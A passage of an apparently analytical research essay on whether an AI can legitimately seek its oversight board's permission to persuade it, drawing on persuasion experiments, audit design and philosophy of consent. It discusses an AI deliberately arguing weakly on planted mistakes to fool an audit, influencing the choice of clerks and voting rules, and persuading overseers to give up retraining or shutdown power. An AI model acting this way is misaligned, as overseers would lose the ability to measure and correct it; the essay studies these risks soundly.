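| Adviser and conversations | True answers | False answers | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that an accepted answer is true, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, final conversations of Experiment 4 | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Human, final conversations of Experiment 4 | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |
| AI, first and final conversations of all the experiments | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 53% |
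| AI, final conversations of Experiment 1 | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 48% |

In Experiment 4, the human advisers won agreement less often than the AI, but their successes were better evidence that they were right. This resembles the invented example, though the difference in how much being right helped each kind of adviser was not statistically significant. The last row is the most worrying, because it shows that the AI did no better with true answers than with false ones on questions where participants had been unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that, across the experiments, being right gave the AI an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points with those who had been 90% confident. So a board member who wants a hearing because her own view of fish seems poorly developed may be especially bad at telling a good case from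 a bad one.

Participants also needed feedback on their answers to learn whom to trust. In Experiment 2, nobody told them whether their answers were right. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. In Experiment 3, participants who learned the correct answers followed the unreliable AI 21% of the time and the reliable one 67% of the time. No one can give the board this kind of feedback on its judgments about the moral importance of fish.

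Experiment 3 complicates the case for a plain request. Some participants got only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among those who received no feedback, hints in the first four rounds persuaded 25% of people when true and 32% when false, while conversations persuaded 81% and 48%. The hints persuaded fewer people, but they also lacked whatever had helped people recognise the truth in the conversations. A fixed form may do better than a hint because it contains checkable facts, but the developer would have to measure its ratio and can't assume it is anywhere near 3.

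Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether telling an AI to use only accurate claims would make it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories than at arguing against them. Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference that could be due to chance. A standard version told to use only accurate claims still lowered belief by about 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

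People may also judge less accurately as a lone persuader becomes more skilled. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single AI adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposing debaters did.

None of these studies measured permission. Adopting an answer about physics differs from letting an AI argue for ten hours, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results would apply to ethics or politics. A developer who wants the board's own ratio would have to run an experiment.

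### An audit with mistaken requests

The audit has to find out whether people's answers depend on who asks, and whether they depend on the merits. It could work like this:

1. An outside panel assembles a set of requests and takes as long as it needs to sort them into those that deserve a hearing and those that rest on a known mistake.
2. A random draw decides, for each participant, which kind of request she gets and who puts it to her. Either the AI asks in its own words, or a clerk hands out the fixed form.
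3. Each participant votes on one request, and the auditors calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each requester.

Randomly assigning people to be asked by the AI or a clerk provides real data for the counterfactual test, because similar people receive similar requests with and without the AI's skill. It also avoids having to compare consent rates from different websites and years. If 98% agreed when the AI asked and 60% when the clerk did, the AI's way of asking would account for the difference, apart from chance.

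The mistaken requests are harder to devise. Nobody knows for certain how much moral weight farmed fish deserve, and a case can merit a hearing even if its conclusion turns out to be false. The panel could avoid disputed moral questions by planting faults in the support for a request. For example, a request might rely on a study of pain in fish that actually measured something else. The AI could also request sessions for opposite conclusions, as in the trials on the fixed form. This is a weaker test, because both cases could deserve a hearing even though the conclusions can't both be right.

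The audit exposes participants to the persuasion it studies, sometimes in favour of falsehoods. They should know beforehand that an adviser may mislead them, and get a correction afterwards. In Costello and colleagues' study, after the AI without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That conversation corrected facts, and a changed moral view might be harder to reverse.

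### Why the board can't test itself

Suppose the developer wants to be able to tell a true consent rate of 80% from one of 60%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.3 is 1 minus that average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Two groups need about 162 people in total, so the audit's four groups need about 325.

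With the board's twelve members split into two groups of six, approval rates of 80% and 60% would differ by about one vote. Even if all six members of one group voted yes and only two of the other did, the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling votes on many requests would help less than it seems, because the same twelve people would vote each time and influence one another.

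Comparing two likelihood ratios can take many more people. If the true rates were those Jones and colleagues found in Experiment 4, an audit would need about 920 people, 230 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of showing that being right helped the human advisers more than the AI. The experiment had 263 final conversations in total, so it isn't surprising that the difference could have been chance.

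### What stand-ins miss

The developer therefore has to test other people in place of the board. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is a useful example. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, and used real stakes to see whether people acted differently afterwards. The researchers also recorded how often the AI used manipulative tactics, separately from whether it succeeded. An audit should do the same, since two persuaders could have the same ratio even if only one relied on pressure.

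Stand-ins haven't spent a year working with this AI, and it hasn't learned from their marks which arguments they like, so an audit could underestimate its power over the real board. An audit could also overestimate that power, because members have a duty to be sceptical and may take a vote more seriously than a paid volunteer does. Familiarity could work either way. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. The members may well both trust AI and use it often.

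Recruiting people who resemble the members would reduce some of these differences. The audit could also put stand-ins in mock boards of twelve that discuss the request before voting, but each board would then count as roughly one participant, so each group would need 81 boards instead of 81 people.

AI models are a cheaper substitute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used AI judges as well as human ones. The AI judges became more accurate when a single adviser was right and much less accurate when the adviser was confidently wrong. But one model's verdicts in debates also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first, which might not be true of the board's members. AI judges are probably good enough for discarding bad drafts of the form before people see them. A developer who simulates the twelve actual members should keep the simulations away from the persuader,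 which could otherwise practice on them.

### A persuader that recognises the test

The audit is reliable only if the AI argues as hard for mistaken requests as for good ones. If the AI recognises a planted mistake, it could deliberately argue weakly and lose the vote. The audit would then wrongly credit the board with spotting the bad request.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI wins 95% of votes on deserving requests and would win 90% on mistaken ones if it tried. The true ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a yes raises a reviewer's confidence that a request is deserving from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the AI deliberately tries to lose 40% of the votes on mistaken requests and wins only 10% of those. Its measured success rate on mistaken requests falls to 58%, the ratio rises to 1.64, and a yes wrongly raises the reviewer's confidence to 62%.

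This can happen without any scheming. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. That is good behaviour in a chatbot, but it spoils a test of whether people can resist a chatbot that is wrong. In a study by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers abandoned false positions in 8.0% of conversations and true positions in only one of 1,467.

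The auditors could have someone read each request and mark whether the AI really tried. They shouldn't simply discard the requests where it didn't. As Jones and colleagues point out, an adviser may give up because the other person has raised an unanswerable objection, and a good board would raise such objections. It would be better to calculate the ratio with and without those requests and report the range.

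An AI that knows it is wrong may be unconvincing even when it tries hard. In Experiment 4, the human advisers had answered every question themselves before the researchers told them which side to take. When they argued against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and 26% with false ones. When they argued for it, the figures were 56% and 43%. The greatest danger to the board is an AI that sincerely holds a mistaken view of fish, so an audit in which the AI knows about the mistakes could make the board look much safer than it is.

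To test how the board handles sincere mistakes, the panel could give the AI a faulty source without telling it. But an AI that checks its sources may notice, and the developer would be deceiving the AI. Real requests that later turn out to rest on an error avoid both problems, because the AI meant them and the board voted on them in earnest. The developer should record these requests from the start, although collecting 81 will take decades if the board hears only a few requests a year.

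## Whether any procedure is free of the persuader's influence

A clerk, an adviser and an audit reduce the AI's influence on the board's vote, but somebody has to choose them. If the AI already works with that person, it may have influenced the choice. The developer could have someone else check the choice, but a critic could then ask whether the AI influenced the selection of the checker.

### Three steps back from the vote

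Suppose the board votes again under a better procedure. A clerk from an outside body hands out the fixed form, an adviser meets the members without the AI, and nine of the twelve vote yes. A reviewer then works backwards through the procedure to find where the AI might have influenced the vote.

1. She starts with the vote. The AI never discussed the request with the members, and an outsider checked every entry on the form, so she finds nothing wrong.
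2. She then looks at how the developer chose the clerk and the adviser. A manager picked both from a shortlist that the AI had drawn up, as it does for most of her purchases. The AI favoured organisations with long experience of public debate, and people who run public debates tend to think that boards should hear arguments out.
3. Finally she looks at the rules, which let the manager choose and require only seven votes. A committee wrote them two years ago, after working for months with an earlier version of the AI. It had answered the committee's questions about voting accurately, but most of its examples used simple majorities, and a higher threshold came to seem eccentric.

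Nobody planned this. The manager asked a routine question, and the dispute about fish hadn't begun when the committee met. Each answer was reasonable on its own, but together they made a yes more likely. The reviewer may have added a fourth step herself if she used the AI to summarise the records.

AI systems can affect people's value judgements without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In some, the AI called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without steering the user back to their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions, so a developer that trains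 on such ratings could unintentionally strengthen the influence. The researchers mostly measured risk, because they seldom saw what users did next, and a person seeking relationship advice is in a different position from a committee writing rules.

Developers already face versions of this regress. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants Claude to have and helps to shape Claude's training. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) said that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way. The post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* complains that Anthropic left this circularity unresolved.

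Neither case shows that a model did anything wrong, and the models' help may have improved both the document and the tests. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise to always consult the latest version of Claude Opus about changes to the document, and to say publicly if it overrides the model. That would give the model more influence, but outsiders could see that influence and allow for it more easily than for influence that comes through routine help.

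Elections, like an AI's request for permission to persuade, depend on a chain of earlier choices. Each election runs under rules that someone made under earlier rules, and if rules were valid only when chosen under earlier valid rules, no election would be valid. The AI's case is worse because one party may have influenced every step, whereas the people who shaped an electoral system usually wanted different things. The reviewer would therefore learn more by checking whether the same party influenced the steps than by searching for the first one.

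### A babysitter who means well

In *Consent across power differentials*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ramana Kumar (2024) asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control. Kumar points out that the stronger party can manipulate any indicator of those wishes, even without meaning to, so good intentions don't solve the problem.

Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different environments, even when the only difference is her own behaviour. Suppose she knows that the child will choose the park if she mentions the ducks and home if she mentions the rain. She sincerely wants the child to decide, but whichever she mentions will determine the choice, and she can also predict what will happen if she mentions neither.

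In many familiar cases of consent between unequal parties, the stronger side has its own agenda, as with advertisers, or colonisers who said they were civilising people. Kumar sets bad motives aside and finds that a difficult part of the problem remains even when the stronger party acts out of love or a strong sense of morality. Kumar counts physical force, the support of others, intelligence, speed and knowledge as power. The board's AI has the last three, but the board can retrain it or shut it down, which is a sort of power no child has over a babysitter.

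Kumar also thinks it too simple to inform people once, get their agreement and then act. Respecting people includes leaving them room to seek recourse, change their minds and realise things they couldn't have anticipated. The only true solution may be to remove the inequality and make decisions jointly, though Kumar doesn't believe this is completely possible. Kumar then raises the harder question of how unequal parties could work out together what form their joint decisions should take. The developer faces the same question when its manager asks the AI for a shortlist. Kumar also wonders whether people's wishes are definite enough to be what we should respect. The post ends without a complete answer, but Kumar's best guess is ongoing dialogue in an inclusive community.

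A developer could reduce the inequality somewhat by slowing the AI down, training the members or using a weaker AI for the sessions. Full equality would defeat the purpose, since an AI that reasoned no better than the board might never have noticed the board's mistake. As a compromise, the stronger AI could find the argument and a person could present it. The AI would still choose which argument the members heard, but it could not adjust its case to each member's reactions.

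The argument also depends on how well the stronger party can predict the weaker one. Kumar's babysitter knows what the child will do. Today's chatbots are much less reliable. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. Kumar describes a limit that the board's AI may be approaching, and a reviewer still needs evidence of how close it is.

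### Rousseau's lawgiver

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), found a similar circle in the founding of a state. He thought that people who live under laws ought to be their authors, but that a people always wants what is good and doesn't always see it, so it needs a legislator of superior intelligence to draft the laws. The legislator can't win the people over by reasoning, because good laws demand sacrifices, and people who haven't lived under such laws can hardly appreciate their benefits. They would already need the public spirit that the laws are supposed to create, so that, in Rousseau's words, "the effect would have to become the cause".

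In Rousseau's solution, the legislator drafts the laws but has no right to enact them, and a draft binds nobody until the people have freely voted for it. Rousseau recalls that Lycurgus gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and that most Greek towns had foreigners write theirs. But the legislator still has to persuade the people to vote for his draft. Since he can use neither force nor reason, he credits the gods with his own wisdom, which Rousseau calls "persuading without convincing".

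The board case resembles this in two ways. The AI wants approval for sessions whose value the members might appreciate only after the sessions have changed them. And even if the AI loses its right to decide, or to ask at all, the members may still vote under its influence. Rousseau's appeal to the gods would be plain trickery if the board's AI tried it, so he protects the people's right to decide but gives up much of what makes the decision theirs.

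The comparison fails in other respects. Rousseau's founders have no good laws to fall back on, whereas the board has working standards it can keep while it thinks. His ideal legislator also has nothing to gain, because his happiness doesn't depend on the people he serves. But the AI stays after the vote, and the members' marks decide how the developer trains the next version. Rousseau's test for false prophets was that tricks create a passing bond and only wisdom creates a lasting one. A board can't use that test on an AI that talks to its members every day, because constant reinforcement could make a mistaken opinion last just as long.

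### Checking a fuel gauge by reading it

Philosophers of knowledge have studied a circle that looks even closer to the board's. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and so believes it is there. We might test whether eyesight is reliable by collecting many beliefs of this kind and counting how many were true. But to check each one, somebody would have to look out of the window or at photographs from a camera. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability draws on that same source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic.

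The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that, in Alston's view, a circular argument can still justify trust in eyesight if eyesight is in fact reliable. But he admits that the same is true of crystal balls, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. A board member could likewise reason that if the AI has improved her judgement over the past year, she can trust her judgement that it has. That reasoning doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know whether the AI has improved her judgement.

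Michael Bergmann, like Aytac, thinks that circularity does harm when people already doubt the source. A man who seriously doubts his colour vision can't restore his confidence by reasoning from the colours he sees. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann argues that people don't have such doubts about their faculties, so they rarely need circular beliefs to settle them. The board does doubt the AI, and can't settle those doubts with judgements that the AI may have formed.

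Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues, with qualifications, that trusting a questionable witness about its own reliability is wrong for the same reason as trusting it about anything else. By the same reasoning, a developer who doesn't let the AI vouch for itself shouldn't accept its shortlist of clerks as neutral either.

The comparison fails because the AI isn't a basic source for the board. In a standard example, Roxanne decides that her fuel gauge is reliable because its readings match her beliefs about the tank, all of which came from the gauge. Bondy argues in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that this gives her no reason to trust it, since a broken gauge would pass the same test. But he adds that real drivers have independent checks, such as whether the needle falls as they drive and rises when they fill up. The board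 has independent checks too, including marks its members made before they met the AI and the opinions of people who have never used it.

Even without outside checks, the board could learn something from the AI's own words. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that when a witness has given rich testimony, someone can examine it critically to judge the witness's reliability. The reviewer could compare the AI's advice on procedure for requests it wanted to succeed with its advice for requests it opposed. If it recommended simple majorities for the requests it favored and nine votes for the others, she has found a problem.

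The fuel gauge example does not help explain authority, however, because Roxanne needs only a true belief about how much fuel is in her tank, and a working gauge gives her one. Even if an AI always steered the board towards the right decision, that decision would still result from the AI's influence.

### Where the questioning could stop

An AI can't have influenced rules that people wrote before it existed, such as the medical rule that an independent person should sometimes seek a patient's consent. But somebody today has to choose that rule over others and decide how it applies to fish, perhaps with the AI's help. Earlier versions of the AI may also have influenced the rules for later ones, as the author list of Claude's constitution illustrates. Later versions can study the rules too. Mowshowitz expects discussion of the constitution to spread through training data, so that future models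 will know if Anthropic changes it.

Old rules pose another risk if they fix values as well as procedures. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a conspiracy theorist. An AI that serves Bob's original values won't show him these theories if he was sensible when it learned them, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and will draw him back if he recovers. A board that fixed its views on fish in advance would run the same risk, which is another reason to fix only the procedure.

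The developer could instead have outsiders write the rules, as the Greek towns did. For a widely used chatbot, outsiders with no exposure to it may be scarce. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points to growing evidence that AI models are making human language more like their own. Still, someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is less exposed than someone who has spent a year discussing moral standards with it. The bigger difficulty is that outsiders have no authority over the board. Their rules take effect only if the developer or the members adopt them, and both work with the AI.

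The board can cancel the remaining sessions and restore an earlier version of the AI, but this may protect it from influence only if it still wants to undo the decision. If Bob's AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist and the developer asked him every year whether to reverse the change, he would presumably say no each time. Waiting may not help much either. Teng and colleagues contrast their chatbot's effect, which lasted at least two weeks, with earlier findings that conformity to other people typically fades within about three days, though their study didn't compare the two directly. So reversal has to happen automatically, or at the request of people whom the sessions haven't changed.

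A standing power to contest the sessions fits Kumar's point about recourse. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* holds that democratic government requires that people can challenge consequential decisions through recognised procedures. Such a power protects the board even if the original vote was defective, but only if somebody wants to complain, and successful persuasion wins over the people most likely to. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes users who don't defend themselves against an AI's influence because they experience it as care or expertise, and others who gradually stop forming their own reasons and consulting people who might disagree. To an outside observer, both groups appear to consent to the influence.

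People sometimes notice the influence afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* found users who had sent messages written by an AI and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those messages presumably had results that the senders could see, while a changed opinion about fish may never have a visible result. The developer should therefore let people outside the board, including members of the public, read the transcripts and contest the sessions.

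The last option is for the AI not to ask. This would prevent the sessions but wouldn't remove its influence, because the AI would still answer questions about fish farming and have to choose what to emphasise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research on how people form preferences and concludes that systems which structure interaction "are never neutral". If the AI asked for sessions only on the moral mistakes it had an interest in correcting, its choice of when to ask would also help set the board's agenda. A general rule against asking would prevent this selectivity, but someone would have to write the rule.

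None of the five procedures is completely free of the AI's influence. But they fail for different reasons, so a developer gains more from combining them than from perfecting one.

### The case for abstaining

Some people will conclude that no procedure can escape the AI's influence and that an AI should never try to change its overseers' moral views. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that people's agreement isn't consent, however much information they have, "if the decision was not truly theirs to begin with". If the AI has influenced the clerk, the rules and the members' own standards, better forms and longer waits only make an invalid permission look more respectable. An AI can't solve this by being sure that it is right, because a mistaken AI could be just as sure.

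Askell and colleagues reason similarly about oversight in general. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight even if Claude is confident in its reasoning, since imperfect training may have given it mistaken views or harmful values. Whether this rules out the board's sessions depends on what counts as undermining. Secretly trying to sway the members would surely count. It is less clear that an open request the board can refuse would count, and Anthropic explicitly doesn't want blind obedience.

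Abstaining does harm when the overseers are badly wrong. Suppose every member of a board in a slave-owning society sincerely believed that slavery was just. They would mark every objection to it as a mistake, and training would make each version of the AI less likely to object. An AI that abstained would respect the board's independence but help entrench its worst belief. Most past societies held some moral view that now seems appalling, so at least some present boards probably do too.

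An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of its moral disputes with the board, and ten sessions convince the board 80% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Count correcting a mistake as a gain of 10 and adopting a new mistake as a loss of 10. On average, the sessions gain

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 10 = 2

and abstaining gains nothing. But a new mistake may do more damage than an old one, because the board will stop catching the answers that rest on it. If it costs 20, the average falls to −0.8 and the AI should abstain. The break-even point is about 17.

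The 60% is the hardest figure to defend, because the board and the AI disagree about it. A defender of abstention can reply that nobody can supply that figure. The reply is strong for subjects on which the AI has no record that outsiders can check, including most moral questions.

The harm done by abstaining also depends on whether anyone else would make the argument. Campaigners already speak up for farmed fish, so if the AI abstained, the board could invite one and still hear the case, though without the AI's skill. Abstaining does far more harm when only the AI has noticed the mistake. In that case, the developer could let the AI report only that it disagrees and how many marks it disputes, and leave people to investigate.

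### How much independence is enough

A less drastic view is that independence comes in degrees and a procedure needs only enough of it. No human decision is free of other people's influence, but we still distinguish a fair trial from a rigged one. Carroll and colleagues found flaws in every goal they examined for an AI that can change people's preferences, but they remain cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose values change, and societies use voting systems despite proofs that none is perfect.

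The regress partly supports this view, because influence can weaken as it passes along a chain. To reach the board through the clerk, the AI has to sway the manager, who has to pick a sympathetic outside body, which has to send a sympathetic clerk. If each step has a 30% chance of happening, all three happen only 2.7% of the time. The table reuses the earlier invented approval rates for a neutral clerk and for one the AI has won over, and treats all successful influence as equally damaging.

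| How the AI's influence could reach the vote | Chance that it does | Likelihood ratio | Reviewer's confidence after a yes, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't | 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| One chain of three separate links, 30% each | 2.7% | 3.7 | 79% |
| Three separate routes (clerk, adviser, rules), 10% each | 27% | 2.2 | 68% |
| One chain in which swaying the manager sways everyone | 30% | 2.1 | 67% |
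| It always does | 100% | 1.1 | 51% |

A long chain of people protects the vote almost completely if they are independent of one another, but it adds nothing if they all rely on the same AI for advice. Having several routes to the vote is also dangerous, even when each is fairly safe, because the AI can influence the vote through any one of them. A developer with limited money should therefore spend it on keeping the AI out of appointments and briefings altogether. Adding another layer of approval helps much less if the new people also use the AI.

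The AI may also have influenced whoever decides how much is enough. The developer could partly address this by testing whether different people reach the same result. It could draw a new clerk and adviser at random from a pool that the AI had no part in choosing, and have a panel from another organisation vote on the same form. If the panel agrees with the board, the AI's influence over any one person probably didn't decide the outcome. If it disagrees, the reviewer has to find out whether the AI or some ordinary difference between the groups explains the disagreement.

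The table concerns evidence, which comes in degrees, but authority may not. A vote that is 79% likely to reflect the merits isn't 79% of an authorisation. A developer can still set a threshold for accepting a vote. Courts similarly have to decide whether outside advice freed someone making a gift from influence, even though influence varies continuously.

### Doing without consent

Both views assume that consent is what would make the sessions legitimate, but others deny this. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa agree that predatory relationships between people of very unequal power, such as professors and students, are wrong, but they deny that the weaker person's consent is always missing. The wrong must therefore sometimes be something other than a lack of consent. A reviewer could similarly accept that the members really consented and still object to the sessions.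 She could also think that some persuasion is acceptable without consent.

Good reasons are one possible substitute for permission. *Constructive Alignment* notes that many institutions treat some preferences as proper targets for change. Health services try to change preferences about smoking that addiction and misinformation have shaped, and a government doesn't need each smoker's permission to run an anti-smoking campaign. On this view, if the case for fish is sound, the board ought to hear it, and the circularity of the vote hardly matters.

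But somebody has to judge the reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that an AI's reasoned justifications can sway people's moral judgements because people see a reasoning AI as unbiased and "ethically literate". If so, the members may overrate the AI's case simply because it comes with reasons. The AI could also describe almost any view it opposes as distorted. It might say that the members undervalue fish only because they grew up eating them, which could be true without showing that their view is wrong. An outside panel could judge the reasons instead, but that again raises the question of who picked the panel.

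The power to contest is a better substitute because it doesn't require agreement about whose reasons are good. People who disagree must be able to find out what the AI is doing, take objections to someone who can stop it, and get an answer. On this view, a board that the AI had swayed into voting yes might still host legitimate sessions if outsiders could halt them. Even a flawless vote wouldn't excuse the sessions if nobody could challenge them.

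Contestation alone, though, would let the AI start persuading tomorrow and wait for complaints. By the time outsiders had read the transcripts, nine members might have changed their minds. Requiring the AI to ask first puts the delay before the persuasion, when refusing is easiest, so contestation works better as an addition to consent than as a replacement.

For a subject like fish, the view that enough independence is sufficient seems the most reasonable, provided that outsiders can also contest the sessions. The board would keep its other standards, campaigners could argue the opposite case, and three unexposed members could continue marking answers. The argument for abstaining is much stronger if the AI wants to persuade the board to give up the power to retrain the AI or shut it down. People could still correct the AI after a mistake about fish, but they might be unable to if they had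 mistakenly given up that power.
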